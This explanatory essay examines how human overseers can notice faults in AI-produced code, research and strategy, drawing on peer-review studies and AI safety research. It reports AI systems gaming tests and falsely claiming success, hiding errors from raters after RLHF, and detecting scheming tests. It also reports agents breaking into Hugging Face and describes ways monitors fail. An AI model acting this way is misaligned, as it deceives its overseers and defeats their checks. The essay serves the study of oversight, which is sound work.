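Christiano's rule of rejecting anything that isn't clearly correct can also apply to the form of the code. A programmer can stick to techniques she understands, but an overseer has to deal with whatever techniques the author chose. The overseer can reduce this disadvantage by insisting on short, simple functions or a programming language that rules out certain mistakes.

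Heartbleed shows how much this can help. "Never read past the end of a message" is a sensible requirement for almost any program, and people can state it without knowing what the program is for. The standard for heartbeat messages already required programs to ignore a request with a false length, but the code did not comply.

Languages such as Java and Rust normally stop a program that tries to read beyond the block of memory it is using. In one of them, the false request would probably have caused a visible error instead of a leak. Even with this protection, a program that reuses one large block for many messages could still return old data from inside it.

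The hospital could set similar rules for its payroll program. It could require every page to check who is asking before it shows any pay data. It could also require the AI to use a well-tested library that allows for clock changes instead of writing its own calculations with clock times. A tool could flag any pay rate that appears in more than one place. These rules would deal with three of the four faults in the table, or at least make them easier to find. But if the next pay deal ties wages to a nurse's skills instead of her shifts, the programmers may still have to rebuild most of the program, and nobody could have tested for that before the deal existed.

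## Research and strategy that are wrong without looking wrong

Anyone who opens a colleague's payslip can prove that the hospital's payroll program has a security hole. Research can be wrong without containing anything so easy to point to.

Suppose the manager asks the AI whether working a late shift followed by an early one harms her nurses. The AI checks two years of records and finds that nurses who work this pattern take 7.1 days of sick leave a year, while other nurses take 9. It concludes that the pattern is harmless. The records are accurate, the arithmetic is right and the AI has hidden nothing.

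The conclusion is still wrong. A hundred nurses started on the pattern. Sixty of them coped well and took 5 sick days a year, as they would have on any rota. The other forty went from 15 days to 20, and thirty of those forty resigned. The AI counted only the seventy who stayed:

$$\frac{60 \times 5 + 10 \times 20}{70} \approx 7.1$$

If nobody had resigned, the average would have been 11 days, compared with 9 for the same hundred nurses on an ordinary rota.

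The manager can't see the thirty missing nurses in the report. To notice the fault, she has to ask who is absent from the table and why they left, as a reviewer judging the study would. A crash or a complaint would alert her without her having to assess the work, but here she can find the fault only by reasoning better than the AI did. Once somebody suspects that the missing nurses matter, she can check in an afternoon by pulling the leavers' sickness records.

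### Sorting research by how people can check it

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. "Number-go-up" research, as he calls it, is the easiest to check because it is judged by whether a measured quantity improved, such as how well a model predicts text from the internet. "Normal science", such as biology or physics, is harder to check. People have to ask whether an experiment was well run, whether the hypothesis fits the other data and what it predicts. They can't answer these questions with a single number, but new experiments keep ruling ideas out. Carlsmith also puts mathematics in this category because people have reliable ways to check a proof.

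"Conceptual research", which includes philosophy, futurism and some political debate, is the hardest case. People think about the question, argue and come to a view, but they don't get to see the answer. Research is conceptual in this sense if people can't test it when they need to, however much thought it took. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because people could check it against experiments and mathematics. A forecast of the world in 2040 will turn out right or wrong, but it is conceptual research for anyone who has to act on it this year.

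Carlsmith thinks people have judged normal science fairly well, but have done worse in fields where experiments are hard to do. Neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled trials. Philosophers still disagree widely, although they often agree on which work is good.

He thinks much AI safety research is normal science, with an advantage over biology because researchers can run experiments on a model at the speed of a computer. He worries most about the conceptual parts, such as working out how a future system might fail, or combining all the evidence into a decision about whether to release it.

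The hospital's sick-leave study went wrong even though it was normal science. The manager had all the data she needed to test the right hypothesis, but nobody had thought of it.

### The piece that nobody mentions

Wentworth raised this problem in the discussion under Carlsmith's essay. He had wanted to know how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between them. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. He believes the lower figure came from people who measured how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between two cells and assumed that the cells were reabsorbing it. He thinks most of it drifts out instead.

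He then imagined a researcher who trusts only experiments. She repeats both measurements and gets the same two answers. She tries other methods, and most give 10 milliseconds, but the 1-millisecond result still recurs every time she repeats that experiment. She will probably conclude that biology is messy and that results depend on the method. It doesn't occur to her that one of the experiments measures something else.

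Carlsmith agreed that normal science involves a lot of this kind of thinking. But if an AI suggested that the lower figure measures drift, people could probably test that, which is why he counts such work as normal science.

Wentworth was more concerned about what the AI leaves out. When he asks a language model whether a paper is missing a key idea, he can usually confirm a gap it names, but he can't confirm an answer that nothing is missing. Models had already praised his own work without pointing out a basic confusion in it.

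Naming one missing idea is enough to show that a paper has a gap, but showing that nothing is missing means ruling out every idea the paper might have needed. Finding a bug is likewise easier than showing there are none, but a tester can at least describe the set of all possible inputs to a program, whereas nobody can describe the set of all ideas a paper might have needed.

Another participant suggested that the AI might only have to raise the considerations it knows about, or be not much worse than human researchers at raising important ones. Wentworth answered that people would still be relying on an assumption they couldn't verify. Carlsmith didn't see why this would be harder than getting an AI to suggest a better language model design, which people could then measure.

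Carlsmith and Wentworth were partly addressing different questions. Carlsmith asked whether safety research is harder to automate than other research, and missed ideas don't show that it is, since human scientists in every field miss them. Wentworth's objection matters more to an overseer who relies on noticing faults, because even an AI that found gaps as well as the best human experts would miss some, and she couldn't tell which papers contained them.

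To estimate how often an AI notices that an important idea is missing, researchers could take finished papers, remove an idea the conclusion depends on, and count how often the AI asks for it. Carlsmith proposes a similar experiment for philosophy, in which researchers write subtly bad arguments, find people who can't see the mistakes on their own, and test whether AI assistance helps them.

### How many errors expert reviewers find

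Medical journals have been planting errors in papers for decades to find out what their reviewers catch. Fiona Godlee and colleagues reported an early trial in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998). They took a paper that a journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' names nor making reviewers sign their reports changed how many they found.

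In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. They put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some reviewers received short training, which barely helped.

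The error reviewers caught most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of reviewers who wanted to reject a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Many reviewers were therefore willing to accept the paper without having noticed one of its worst flaws.

Journals usually ask more than one person. If each reviewer has a one-in-three chance of finding an error, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three reviewers finds it is

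$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 \approx 0.70$$

Adding reviewers helps least with the errors that a single reviewer is most likely to miss. If 60% of reviewers would notice an error, at least one of three reviewers will catch it about 94% of the time, compared with about 14% if only 5% would notice it.

Reviewers are no better at finding flaws that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in real randomised trials.

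How closely reviewers look also depends on what a paper concludes. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment by Emerson and colleagues, who sent 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of the same trial. The treatment worked in one version and made no difference in the other. Reviewers found more errors in the version with no difference and rated its methods lower, although the methods were identical. The hospital's manager would be pleased to read that her rota is harmless, so she may look less hard for a flaw in the study.

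A model could do some of this reading for her. In 2025 Guijin Son and colleagues built a test called SPOT from 83 published papers containing 91 errors, each serious enough to have led to a correction or a retraction. The best model they tried, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error. Some of the other problems may have been real errors that nobody had confirmed. Models have improved a lot since then, so a current model may do much better. As with planted bugs, though, people couldn't tell from a high score how well the model finds errors that nobody has noticed.

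People who have already answered a research question are the best placed to judge an AI's answer to it. Suppose a developer gives an agent the research question of an unpublished paper and asks the paper's authors to assess the result. After months on the question, they would know which ideas the answer depends on and would probably notice if one was missing. An overseer seldom has such judges, because she usually gives an AI questions that nobody has answered yet.

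### Results that come with a check

Some research needs no such expert. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that no fifth power is the sum of fewer than five other fifth powers (of positive whole numbers). Nearly two hundred years later, Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to find that

$$27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5$$

Anyone with a calculator can confirm this, even if they don't know how to search for such numbers and have no reason to trust whoever found them.

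A program such as Lean can check a formal proof too, by testing whether each step follows from the ones before. A reader still has to check that the theorem's formal statement means what she thinks it means, but she doesn't have to follow the argument.

Suppose a developer releases several hundred mathematical manuscripts by the same model, and only some include Lean proofs. A reader can accept the theorems that have Lean proofs even if the model is far better at mathematics than she is. For the others, somebody has to read and judge the argument, and a false step may look like a correct one. Since one model wrote them all, this difference doesn't come from the author's honesty or ability.

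Experiments can also have a target that people can measure. One example from safety research concerns what happens when a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Suppose the weak model scores $w$ on a test, the strong model scores $s$ after learning from the weak one's answers, and the strong model would score $c$ if it learned from correct answers. Researchers then calculate the "performance gap recovered":

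$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}$$

If a weak model scores 60%, and a strong model scores 75% when trained on the weak model's answers but would have scored 80% if trained on correct ones, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. Bowkis and colleagues note that AI agents already do research aimed at raising this number. An overseer can see whether the agents succeed without reading their reasoning, as long as the agents haven't tampered with the test.

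But researchers can calculate $c$ only for tasks with known answers, and they want the method for tasks where nobody knows the answers. Someone has to judge whether success on one kind of task predicts success on the other. In Carlsmith's terms, the work began as number-go-up research and has become conceptual. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to start inventing their own measures. A flaw in one of these measures would affect all later research that tries to improve scores on it.

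### Letting experiments do the judging

To avoid judging any reasoning, a developer could let AI systems invent methods for making models safe, train models with those methods, and keep whatever passes a set of safety tests. *Automation collapse* explains why this saves less human work than it seems to. Passing the tests is evidence of safety only if an unsafe model would have failed them, and someone has to argue that it would. If people make that argument, they have to examine the whole arrangement as carefully as a method they had designed themselves. If an AI makes it, people still have to judge the AI's reasoning.

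It is easy to justify trusting a test of whether a model can multiply, because the developer needs only a list of correct products. It is much harder to argue that a model that behaves well in a laboratory will also behave well when it has real power, because the model may respond to differences between the two settings that the tests' designers never considered.

Experiments can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose an AI tester tries thousands of rewordings of a harmless request until one makes a well-behaved model do something alarming. The final wording looks natural, so a person who reads the exchange will think she has noticed a dangerous fault, even though users might almost never write that sentence. She can discount the result only if she understands how the tester found it, so it can take judgment to interpret even an obvious sign that something is wrong.

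### Errors without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents with no hidden aim could still produce a safety assessment that looks convincing but is badly wrong, so that a developer releases a dangerous system in good faith. They set aside deliberate sabotage by a system with a hidden aim, which is often the focus of discussions of AI-run safety research.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success. Some are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. On others, human judgment errs in a consistent direction, and agents that learn from it will learn the same errors. Bowkis and colleagues think safety research contains many such tasks. Researchers can't give an advanced system the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it does, so they study substitutes,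 such as honesty tests or smaller models, and then have to decide what the results imply about the real system.

Even work that looks routine involves such decisions. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, build the test situations, interpret what the model does and decide what to report. Each choice may seem minor to a reviewer, but together they can determine whether the experiment reveals anything.

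Human research contains undetected errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect the errors in AI research to be harder to find:

- Developers train agents on human approval, so the errors that survive tend to be ones that people overlook.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't make, and reviewers may not think to look for them.
- Agents built from the same model and data tend to share mistakes, which makes agreement between them less informative.
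- Agents can produce so much research that nobody can keep track of how all the results depend on one another.
- Some arguments may rest on concepts that people can't follow.

An AI agent might make an unfamiliar mistake, such as saving a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden aim) in a file called "scheming_test.py". If the model being tested can see the file name, it can detect the test. A reviewer could correct this in seconds but might read the whole experiment without looking at the name. Models can also pick up subtler clues, such as signs of who wrote a text, that a reviewer wouldn't know to check.

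These are reasons to expect a difference, but nobody has yet measured how large it is. On the other hand, an agent can rerun every analysis in a paper and recheck every reference, which human reviewers seldom have time to do. This should remove many ordinary mistakes, but it wouldn't have helped with the hospital's study, where rerunning the analysis gives 7.1 days every time.

Most of the evidence Bowkis and colleagues cite from current systems is about cruder failures. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of cases. Researchers could recognise these claims as false because they had deliberately chosen impossible tasks, but on an open research question they wouldn't know in advance that a claim of success must be false.

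### Ten papers that share an assumption

A body of research can mislead even if every paper in it is careful, for example when ten safety papers share a false assumption. Bowkis and colleagues describe a case in which the assumption is a theory of why AI agents behave as they do.

To see how much this matters, suppose, with invented figures, that the developer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the system is unsafe. A safe system always produces a favourable paper, while an unsafe one does so half the time. If the ten papers are independent, the chance that an unsafe system would produce ten favourable ones is $1/2^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. After reading ten favourable papers, the developer should put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 0.1%.

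Now suppose there is a probability $q$ that the shared theory is false, and that if it is false, all the papers come out favourable whatever the system is like. With $n$ papers, the chance that the system is unsafe is then

$$\frac{q + (1-q)\,2^{-n}}{1 + q + (1-q)\,2^{-n}}$$

If $q$ is 20% and $n$ is 10, this comes to about 17%. It would still be about 17% after a hundred papers, because another paper based on the same theory doesn't test the theory.

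The developer could reach the right figure if it knew about the shared assumption and had a sensible estimate of $q$. But if nobody has stated the assumption, the developer has no reason to revise the 0.1%.

A developer could ask an agent to pick out the few most important papers, so that people have less to combine, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that people must then trust the agent's choice. They also suggest having agents produce a small number of new studies that capture what the whole body of research has established. The developer would score the new studies by how well another agent could predict the original papers' conclusions from them alone. This would make the research easier to follow. A high score would mean that the new studies represent the old ones faithfully, but both could share the same false assumption.

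### How science finds its mistakes

Science makes progress despite the errors that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, and it is the most serious challenge to their argument. In the nineteenth century most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. They gave up the idea after Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect its effects in 1887 and Einstein published a theory in 1905 that didn't require it. The error came to light because other researchers built on the idea and eventually an experiment didn't produce the result it predicted, so nobody had to find the error by reading the original papers closely.

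This works less well where hypotheses are hard to test. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published the results of repeating 100 experiments from leading journals. Of the original experiments, 97% had reported a statistically significant effect, compared with 36% of the repeats. The original papers had passed peer review, and other psychologists had been citing them for years. Some of the repeats may have failed by chance or because researchers ran them differently, but it took a deliberate effort to discover a problem of this size.

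According to a commenter under Carlsmith's essay, correction in a science like geology usually starts with a few people with good judgment, who see from indirect evidence that an idea such as plate tectonics is right. They then collect more and more direct evidence until the others have to accept it. Philosophers have no equivalent way to settle a dispute, so bad ideas can survive, and the people who hold them can appoint others who agree.

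Bowkis and colleagues think the main obstacle in safety research is that correction may come too late. If an assessment is too optimistic, the developer may find out only when a system it has released does serious harm. Another commenter contrasted this with research that makes AI more capable, where a failed project costs money and the researchers try again.

Developers can still learn from the failures of current systems. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company learned that its safeguards were weaker than it had believed, and it has since added alarms that respond in real time. Researchers can also test safety methods on models too weak to do much damage, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that misconduct in these models is often easy to catch. Their argument applies to a system that could do irreparable harm before anyone corrected the mistake. People would have to manage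 that system using lessons from weaker ones, and judging how far those lessons apply is another fuzzy task that is hard to supervise.

### Decisions that happen once

Strategy is even less self-correcting than science. Carlsmith notes that people can eventually see whether a business strategy made money, but that such results come slowly and there are few to learn from.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, examines when people can learn good judgment from experience. Kahneman was known for studying errors in intuition and Klein for studying experts whose intuitions were good, and they set out to find where they disagreed. They concluded that skilled intuition requires a situation with regular clues to what will happen next, and enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those clues. Experienced nurses in neonatal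 intensive care meet both conditions, and some could tell that a premature baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't meet them. A person's confidence in their judgment is a poor guide to whether they meet the conditions.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was admired for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues with his fingers without washing his hands in between, so he was giving them the disease. The only sign of his mistake was that his predictions kept coming true, which he and his colleagues took as evidence of skill.

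Suppose the hospital's AI recommends training new nurses locally over the next five years instead of recruiting them from abroad. The directors can read its reasons, which are sensible, but so are the reasons for recruiting abroad. Five years later, they will know whether the hospital has enough nurses, but not whether recruiting abroad would have left it with fewer, or with as many for half the money. The hospital can't run the same five years twice, and another hospital that chose differently would also differ in its pay, location and competitors.

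The directors might instead judge the AI by its record over many decisions. Suppose a good adviser is right 60% of the time on questions with two options, and a worthless one is right 50% of the time. The directors would need to see how about 150 decisions turned out to have an 80% chance of telling the two apart at the usual 5% significance level. If the hospital makes two decisions of this size a year, that will take 75 years. The directors would also need a way to tell which option was right each time, and they usually have none.

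When people can't judge a piece of advice, they often judge its source. Carlsmith compares this with a detective who believes an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because she doubts that the suspect could have invented it. The same story would be much weaker evidence if it came from a superintelligence. People can study how an AI behaves on problems they can check. For example, they could train it on easy physics problems, see whether it also does well on harder ones, and use the result to estimate how it will do on problems that are too hard for them. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can confirm such an estimate without being able to judge the hardest problems. A good record on weekly rotas is some evidence about an AI's five-year plans, but the directors can't measure how strong that evidence is.

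The directors can make a bad plan somewhat easier to notice by asking for predictions with dates. If local training is the right policy, the AI might predict that at least 40 students will enrol in the first year and that 30 of them will still be on the course in the second. If only 12 enrol, the directors will know within a year that the plan has gone wrong, without being experts on staffing. But somebody has to choose predictions that would fail if the plan were bad. Forty students might enrol and do well even if the course prepares them for work the hospital will no longer need by the time they qualify.

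## What training and selection do to the visible signs

Overseers act on the faults they notice, and this can make later faults harder to notice. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth imagines a software executive who is worried about the number of error messages on his dashboard. He gives developers a bonus for changes that reduce the number and docks their pay for changes that increase it. The developers stop writing code that reports errors, so the software fails silently. The dashboard looks better, but customers still have the same problems. Over time their experience probably gets worse, because the company no longer sees what it needs to fix.

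Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same effect. People reward an AI for results that look good to them, so training fixes some faults and makes others harder to see. The AI doesn't have to intend this or even be very capable. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. The hand learned to hover in front of the ball, which looked to viewers like a grasp.

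Wentworth points out that when companies reward employees for hiding problems, as they do all the time, the problems often become public only after a disaster. He accepts that humanity has survived these disasters, but he thinks this is because it is hard to wipe out the human species with twentieth-century technology.

### A better record and worse letters

Suppose the hospital has an AI write letters telling patients how to take their medicines. Staff check every letter and hold back those in which they notice a mistake. Let $p$ be the share of letters with a mistake and $d$ the detection rate, and suppose staff never hold back a sound letter. They then hold back a share $pd$ of all letters, and the share of the remaining letters that contain a mistake is

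$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

At first, 20% of the letters contain a mistake, and staff notice 90% of these. Out of 1,000 letters, they hold back 180 and send 820, of which 20 are faulty. The developer then trains the AI to write letters that staff will pass. A few months later, staff hold back only 60 letters in 1,000. The table shows two possible explanations.

| | Letters with a mistake | Mistakes staff notice | Letters held back | Faulty share of letters sent |
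|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 90% | 18% | 2.4% |
| After training that removed mistakes | 6.7% | 90% | 6% | 0.7% |
| After training that hid mistakes | 20% | 30% | 6% | 14.9% |

The hospital's records look the same whether training removed the AI's mistakes or hid them. But for every 1,000 letters the AI writes, patients receive about 7 faulty ones if training removed the mistakes and 140 if it hid them.

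To find out which has happened, somebody has to measure $p$ or $d$ independently after the training. The hospital could pick 30 letters at random from those that staff passed and ask a pharmacist to check each one, taking as long as she needs. Her chance of finding no mistakes is less than 1% if training hid them and about 81% if training removed them. She has to judge each letter properly, which noticing was supposed to make unnecessary, but there are only 30. The method fails if she overlooks the same mistakes as the staff. If the developer then trains the AI on her verdicts, the hospital will need a new check, one that the AI hasn't learned to pass.

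Planting mistakes would also work, but only if they resembled the ones the AI makes after training, since staff may still catch 90% of the obvious mistakes it made before.

### Fixing some faults while hiding others

A commenter under Wentworth's essay objected that he treats finding and fixing problems as if it either works or fails. The commenter wrote that feedback training partly works and partly fails, and that it may fix enough faults to make the difference between success and failure.

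Both can happen at once in the letters example. Suppose that 180 of the original 200 mistakes were obvious and staff always noticed them, while the other 20 were subtle and staff always missed them. If training removes only the obvious mistakes, the detection rate falls from 90% to zero. Yet the letters sent are slightly better than before, with 2% faulty instead of 2.4%. A falling detection rate therefore doesn't prove that training has hidden anything, because the rate also falls when training removes the mistakes that are easy to notice.

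But suppose training removes 175 of the obvious mistakes and makes the other five subtle. Now 2.5% of the letters sent are faulty, slightly more than before training. Staff had been catching all the obvious mistakes anyway, so making fewer than 3% of them subtle was enough to cancel the benefit to patients. The hospital still gains, because it no longer has to redo 180 letters.

Wentworth replied to the commenter that companies will fix visible problems whether or not safety researchers help, because customers complain and engineers file bug reports. He admitted that this was not his main reason for disagreeing. He thinks that relying on people to find and fix problems will almost certainly fail for AI as capable as humans in all areas. The commenter thought this confidence was unjustified, partly because Wentworth's essay draws on an argument by Christiano, who thinks the danger is much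 smaller.

### Training on what raters approve

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on human approval makes its wrong answers harder for people to spot. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

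The researchers trained the reading model using either a reward model based on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments or a general reward model based on people's preferences between chatbots.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
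| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training, although people approved of them more often. Raters caught about 70% of the incorrect programs before training and 52% after. Wen and colleagues compared the two versions only on questions that both got wrong, so the drop did not happen because training had removed the easy mistakes. The raters didn't put in less effort either, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests.

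The programming task shows how the signs disappeared. In a pilot study, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but after training some passed every one. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, so raters understood less of it and had to rely more on their tests. In one comparison, the untrained model's wrong program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed at least one of the rater's. The trained model's wrong program passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed all of the rater's.

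As a control, the researchers also trained models with a reward based on whether their answers were correct. These models became more accurate, and people accepted their wrong answers far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than training itself.

Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier work, such a detector had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than chance in this experiment, which supports the suspicion that planted faults are easier to find than unplanned ones. One possible reason is that the earlier model produced flaws in response to a cue, whereas the model in this experiment may have had no internal sign that its program was wrong.

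### A second look at the experiment

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this work and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the reading model saw only about the first tenth of a typical passage. The researchers had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and it judged that the cuts made 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward model saw none of the passage, so it could not reward correct answers. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, the model learned to choose the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time.

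They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could handle long texts, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. They concluded that the missing text fully explained the original result in this setting, but their follow-up test doesn't quite support that. When they removed the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The choice of model or one of their other changes must therefore have mattered too.

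In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, members of the original team defended their set-up as realistic. They wrote that common training tools cut off long texts and that many companies can't afford to avoid this. They also said they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to read a long document.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the raters' error rates still describe how people judged those particular models. But ordinary training might not produce such models. The programming result is somewhat more reliable. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense programs, but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

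The two results for the reading task also suggest when hiding is likely. When the model couldn't see the passage, it could get a higher reward only by sounding convincing. Once it could see the passage, it could also get a higher reward by being right, and it did. Feedback training may therefore be safest on work that the AI can do well and the raters can check. When the work is beyond either of them, being right does less to raise the AI's reward. The critics don't dispute the general danger, and note that released products trained on users' reactions have already misled people. GPT-4o's flattery is the best-known case.

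### Raters who see only the log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied the problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that raters are consistent and know what they want but see only part of what the AI did. In their main example, an AI has to install two pieces of software, and the rater reads a log. The AI can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the second installation fails and the AI has suppressed the error, the log looks exactly as it would if the AI had never attempted that installation.

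Suppose, with invented figures, that the rater gives a visible failure a value of −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. When the log doesn't mention the second program, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI is hiding a failure. She therefore values that log at $0.2 \times (-6) = -1.2$, so the AI scores better by hiding its failure than by showing it. This remains true until she puts the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

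The rater can also be too suspicious. In a second example, the normal log contains nothing about a successful installation. If the rater suspects that the missing entry means the AI skipped the installation, the AI can get a higher score by printing a long, detailed log that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification and compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard he worked, leaving no time to plan next steps.

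They proved that, in this kind of setting, training on what raters see leads to one of these two problems whenever it favours the wrong behaviour. The argument is short. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which a rater overestimates an AI's work and $E^-$ the average amount by which she underestimates it. Then

$$\text{apparent value} - \text{true value} = E^+ - E^-$$

Suppose training on a person's feedback produces an AI that looks better to her than the best possible AI would but is actually worse. The gap between how good the AI looks to her and how good it is must then be larger than it would be for the best AI. So she must either overestimate it more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is the source of overjustification. Deceptive inflation in this sense doesn't require any intent to deceive.

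A developer might correct for this by working out what the rater believed when she gave her score. If a rater rewards the robot hand because she thinks it has grasped the ball, the developer can credit the reward to grasping instead of hovering. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea and suggests that existing AI models could help estimate what raters believe. The work is purely theoretical. In the earlier paper, Lang and colleagues tried the correction on simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. The correction found the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed, though they attribute one of the three to luck.

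Even knowing exactly what a rater believes may not be enough to infer her preferences from her scores. When the second installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the AI suppressed errors, so she has to give both cases the same score. We therefore can't tell from her scores how much she would mind the suppression if she knew about it. More feedback of the same kind won't settle this, because raters need a fuller view of what the AI did.

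### The lake and the ocean

People who hope to make AI corrigible step by step face the same problem, because they plan to find examples of bad behaviour and train them away. Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* compares this to building a cargo ship that can be tested only on a lake. The early versions leak, move too slowly or tip when badly loaded. These faults are easy to see, and the builder fixes them one by one until the ship passes every test. But the customer needs a ship that can survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and the builder can't test for storms, salt water or ageing bolts on the lake.

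Shipbuilders can still succeed, because they have a theory of what will differ at sea. They can estimate the greatest force waves could exert, test each part's strength separately and allow for rust. Gillen thinks AI developers have no comparable theory. In his comparison, the storm stands for the situation after an AI has helped run ten large research projects, learned from its mistakes, thought deeply about its own aims and helped to redesign itself. Developers can't easily predict which flaws would appear only then.

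He gives human examples of such flaws. Someone may follow good habits because parents and teachers approved of them, then drop them after examining them closely. Someone else may be guided by an imagined mentor, but know the mentor's blind spots well enough to do things the mentor would overlook. Both behave well in ordinary life, and a test would not reveal either flaw.

Gillen argues that testing removes the faults it can detect and then leads to no further improvement. Training against a bad behaviour also destroys evidence. The behaviour will stop, but the developer won't know whether the training removed the cause or only taught the AI to pass the test. The same could happen to worrying passages in a model's written reasoning. Gillen expects developers to retrain a few times until such passages disappear, and then to trust the AI with more freedom.

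He accepts that each fault people find and fix improves the odds a little, but he doubts that the improvement continues for long. He lists flaws that would pass every available test and asks how likely each one is, which leads him to think the step-by-step approach is nearly certain to fail. He acknowledges that someone who looks for imaginary flaws may find too many.

A reader asked why an AI couldn't notice a problem in itself and warn people before the problem took over. Gillen agreed this could happen, but he thought many such changes would be abrupt, because an AI that realises it doesn't endorse a habit may drop it at once. The reader replied that people often take years to break habits they have rejected, and tend to lose a religion in stages, with doubts at each one. Gillen granted that religion was a decent analogy and that people might sometimes catch an AI's doubts in time. If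 such changes are slow and the AI reports its doubts, developers may have many chances to notice them.

### A system that looks for its own faults

Max Harms, who proposed training AI for corrigibility alone, is more hopeful about such reports. He wrote *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* after Wentworth challenged his proposal and pointed to the essay about the software executive. Harms considers an attempt to build a corrigible superintelligence reckless and agrees that it would probably fail. He disagrees only with Wentworth's certainty.

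Harms imagines an AI that can do the work of about a thousand brilliant people. Its developers have trained it on a huge number of examples of corrigible behaviour, some of them mistaken, and they can read its thoughts. Security experts guard it, and it answers to one wise and cautious person. Harms expects this AI to be nearly corrigible and therefore to search its own mind for schemes and problems and report what it finds. If people also watch it closely, he sees no reason why its remaining faults must stay hidden.

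He sorts the dangers into three groups and guesses how likely each is to ruin the project. He gives 25% to a sudden jump in the AI's abilities, 50% to deception and hidden problems, and 70% to confusion about what corrigibility is. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is

$$0.75 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \approx 0.11$$

Harms describes this as thinking out loud, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that the dangers are independent. The chance of success could be as high as 30% if the dangers tended to affect the same projects, or zero if they tended to affect different ones.

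In a comment under Harms's essay, Wentworth argued against the idea that the AI would search its own mind. He wrote that training can reward reports that sound as though they came from such a search but can't directly reward the search itself. Inventing a plausible report may be easier than producing a true one, and it may sometimes earn a better score. He noted that current models, like people, often settle on an answer and then make up a story about how they reached it.

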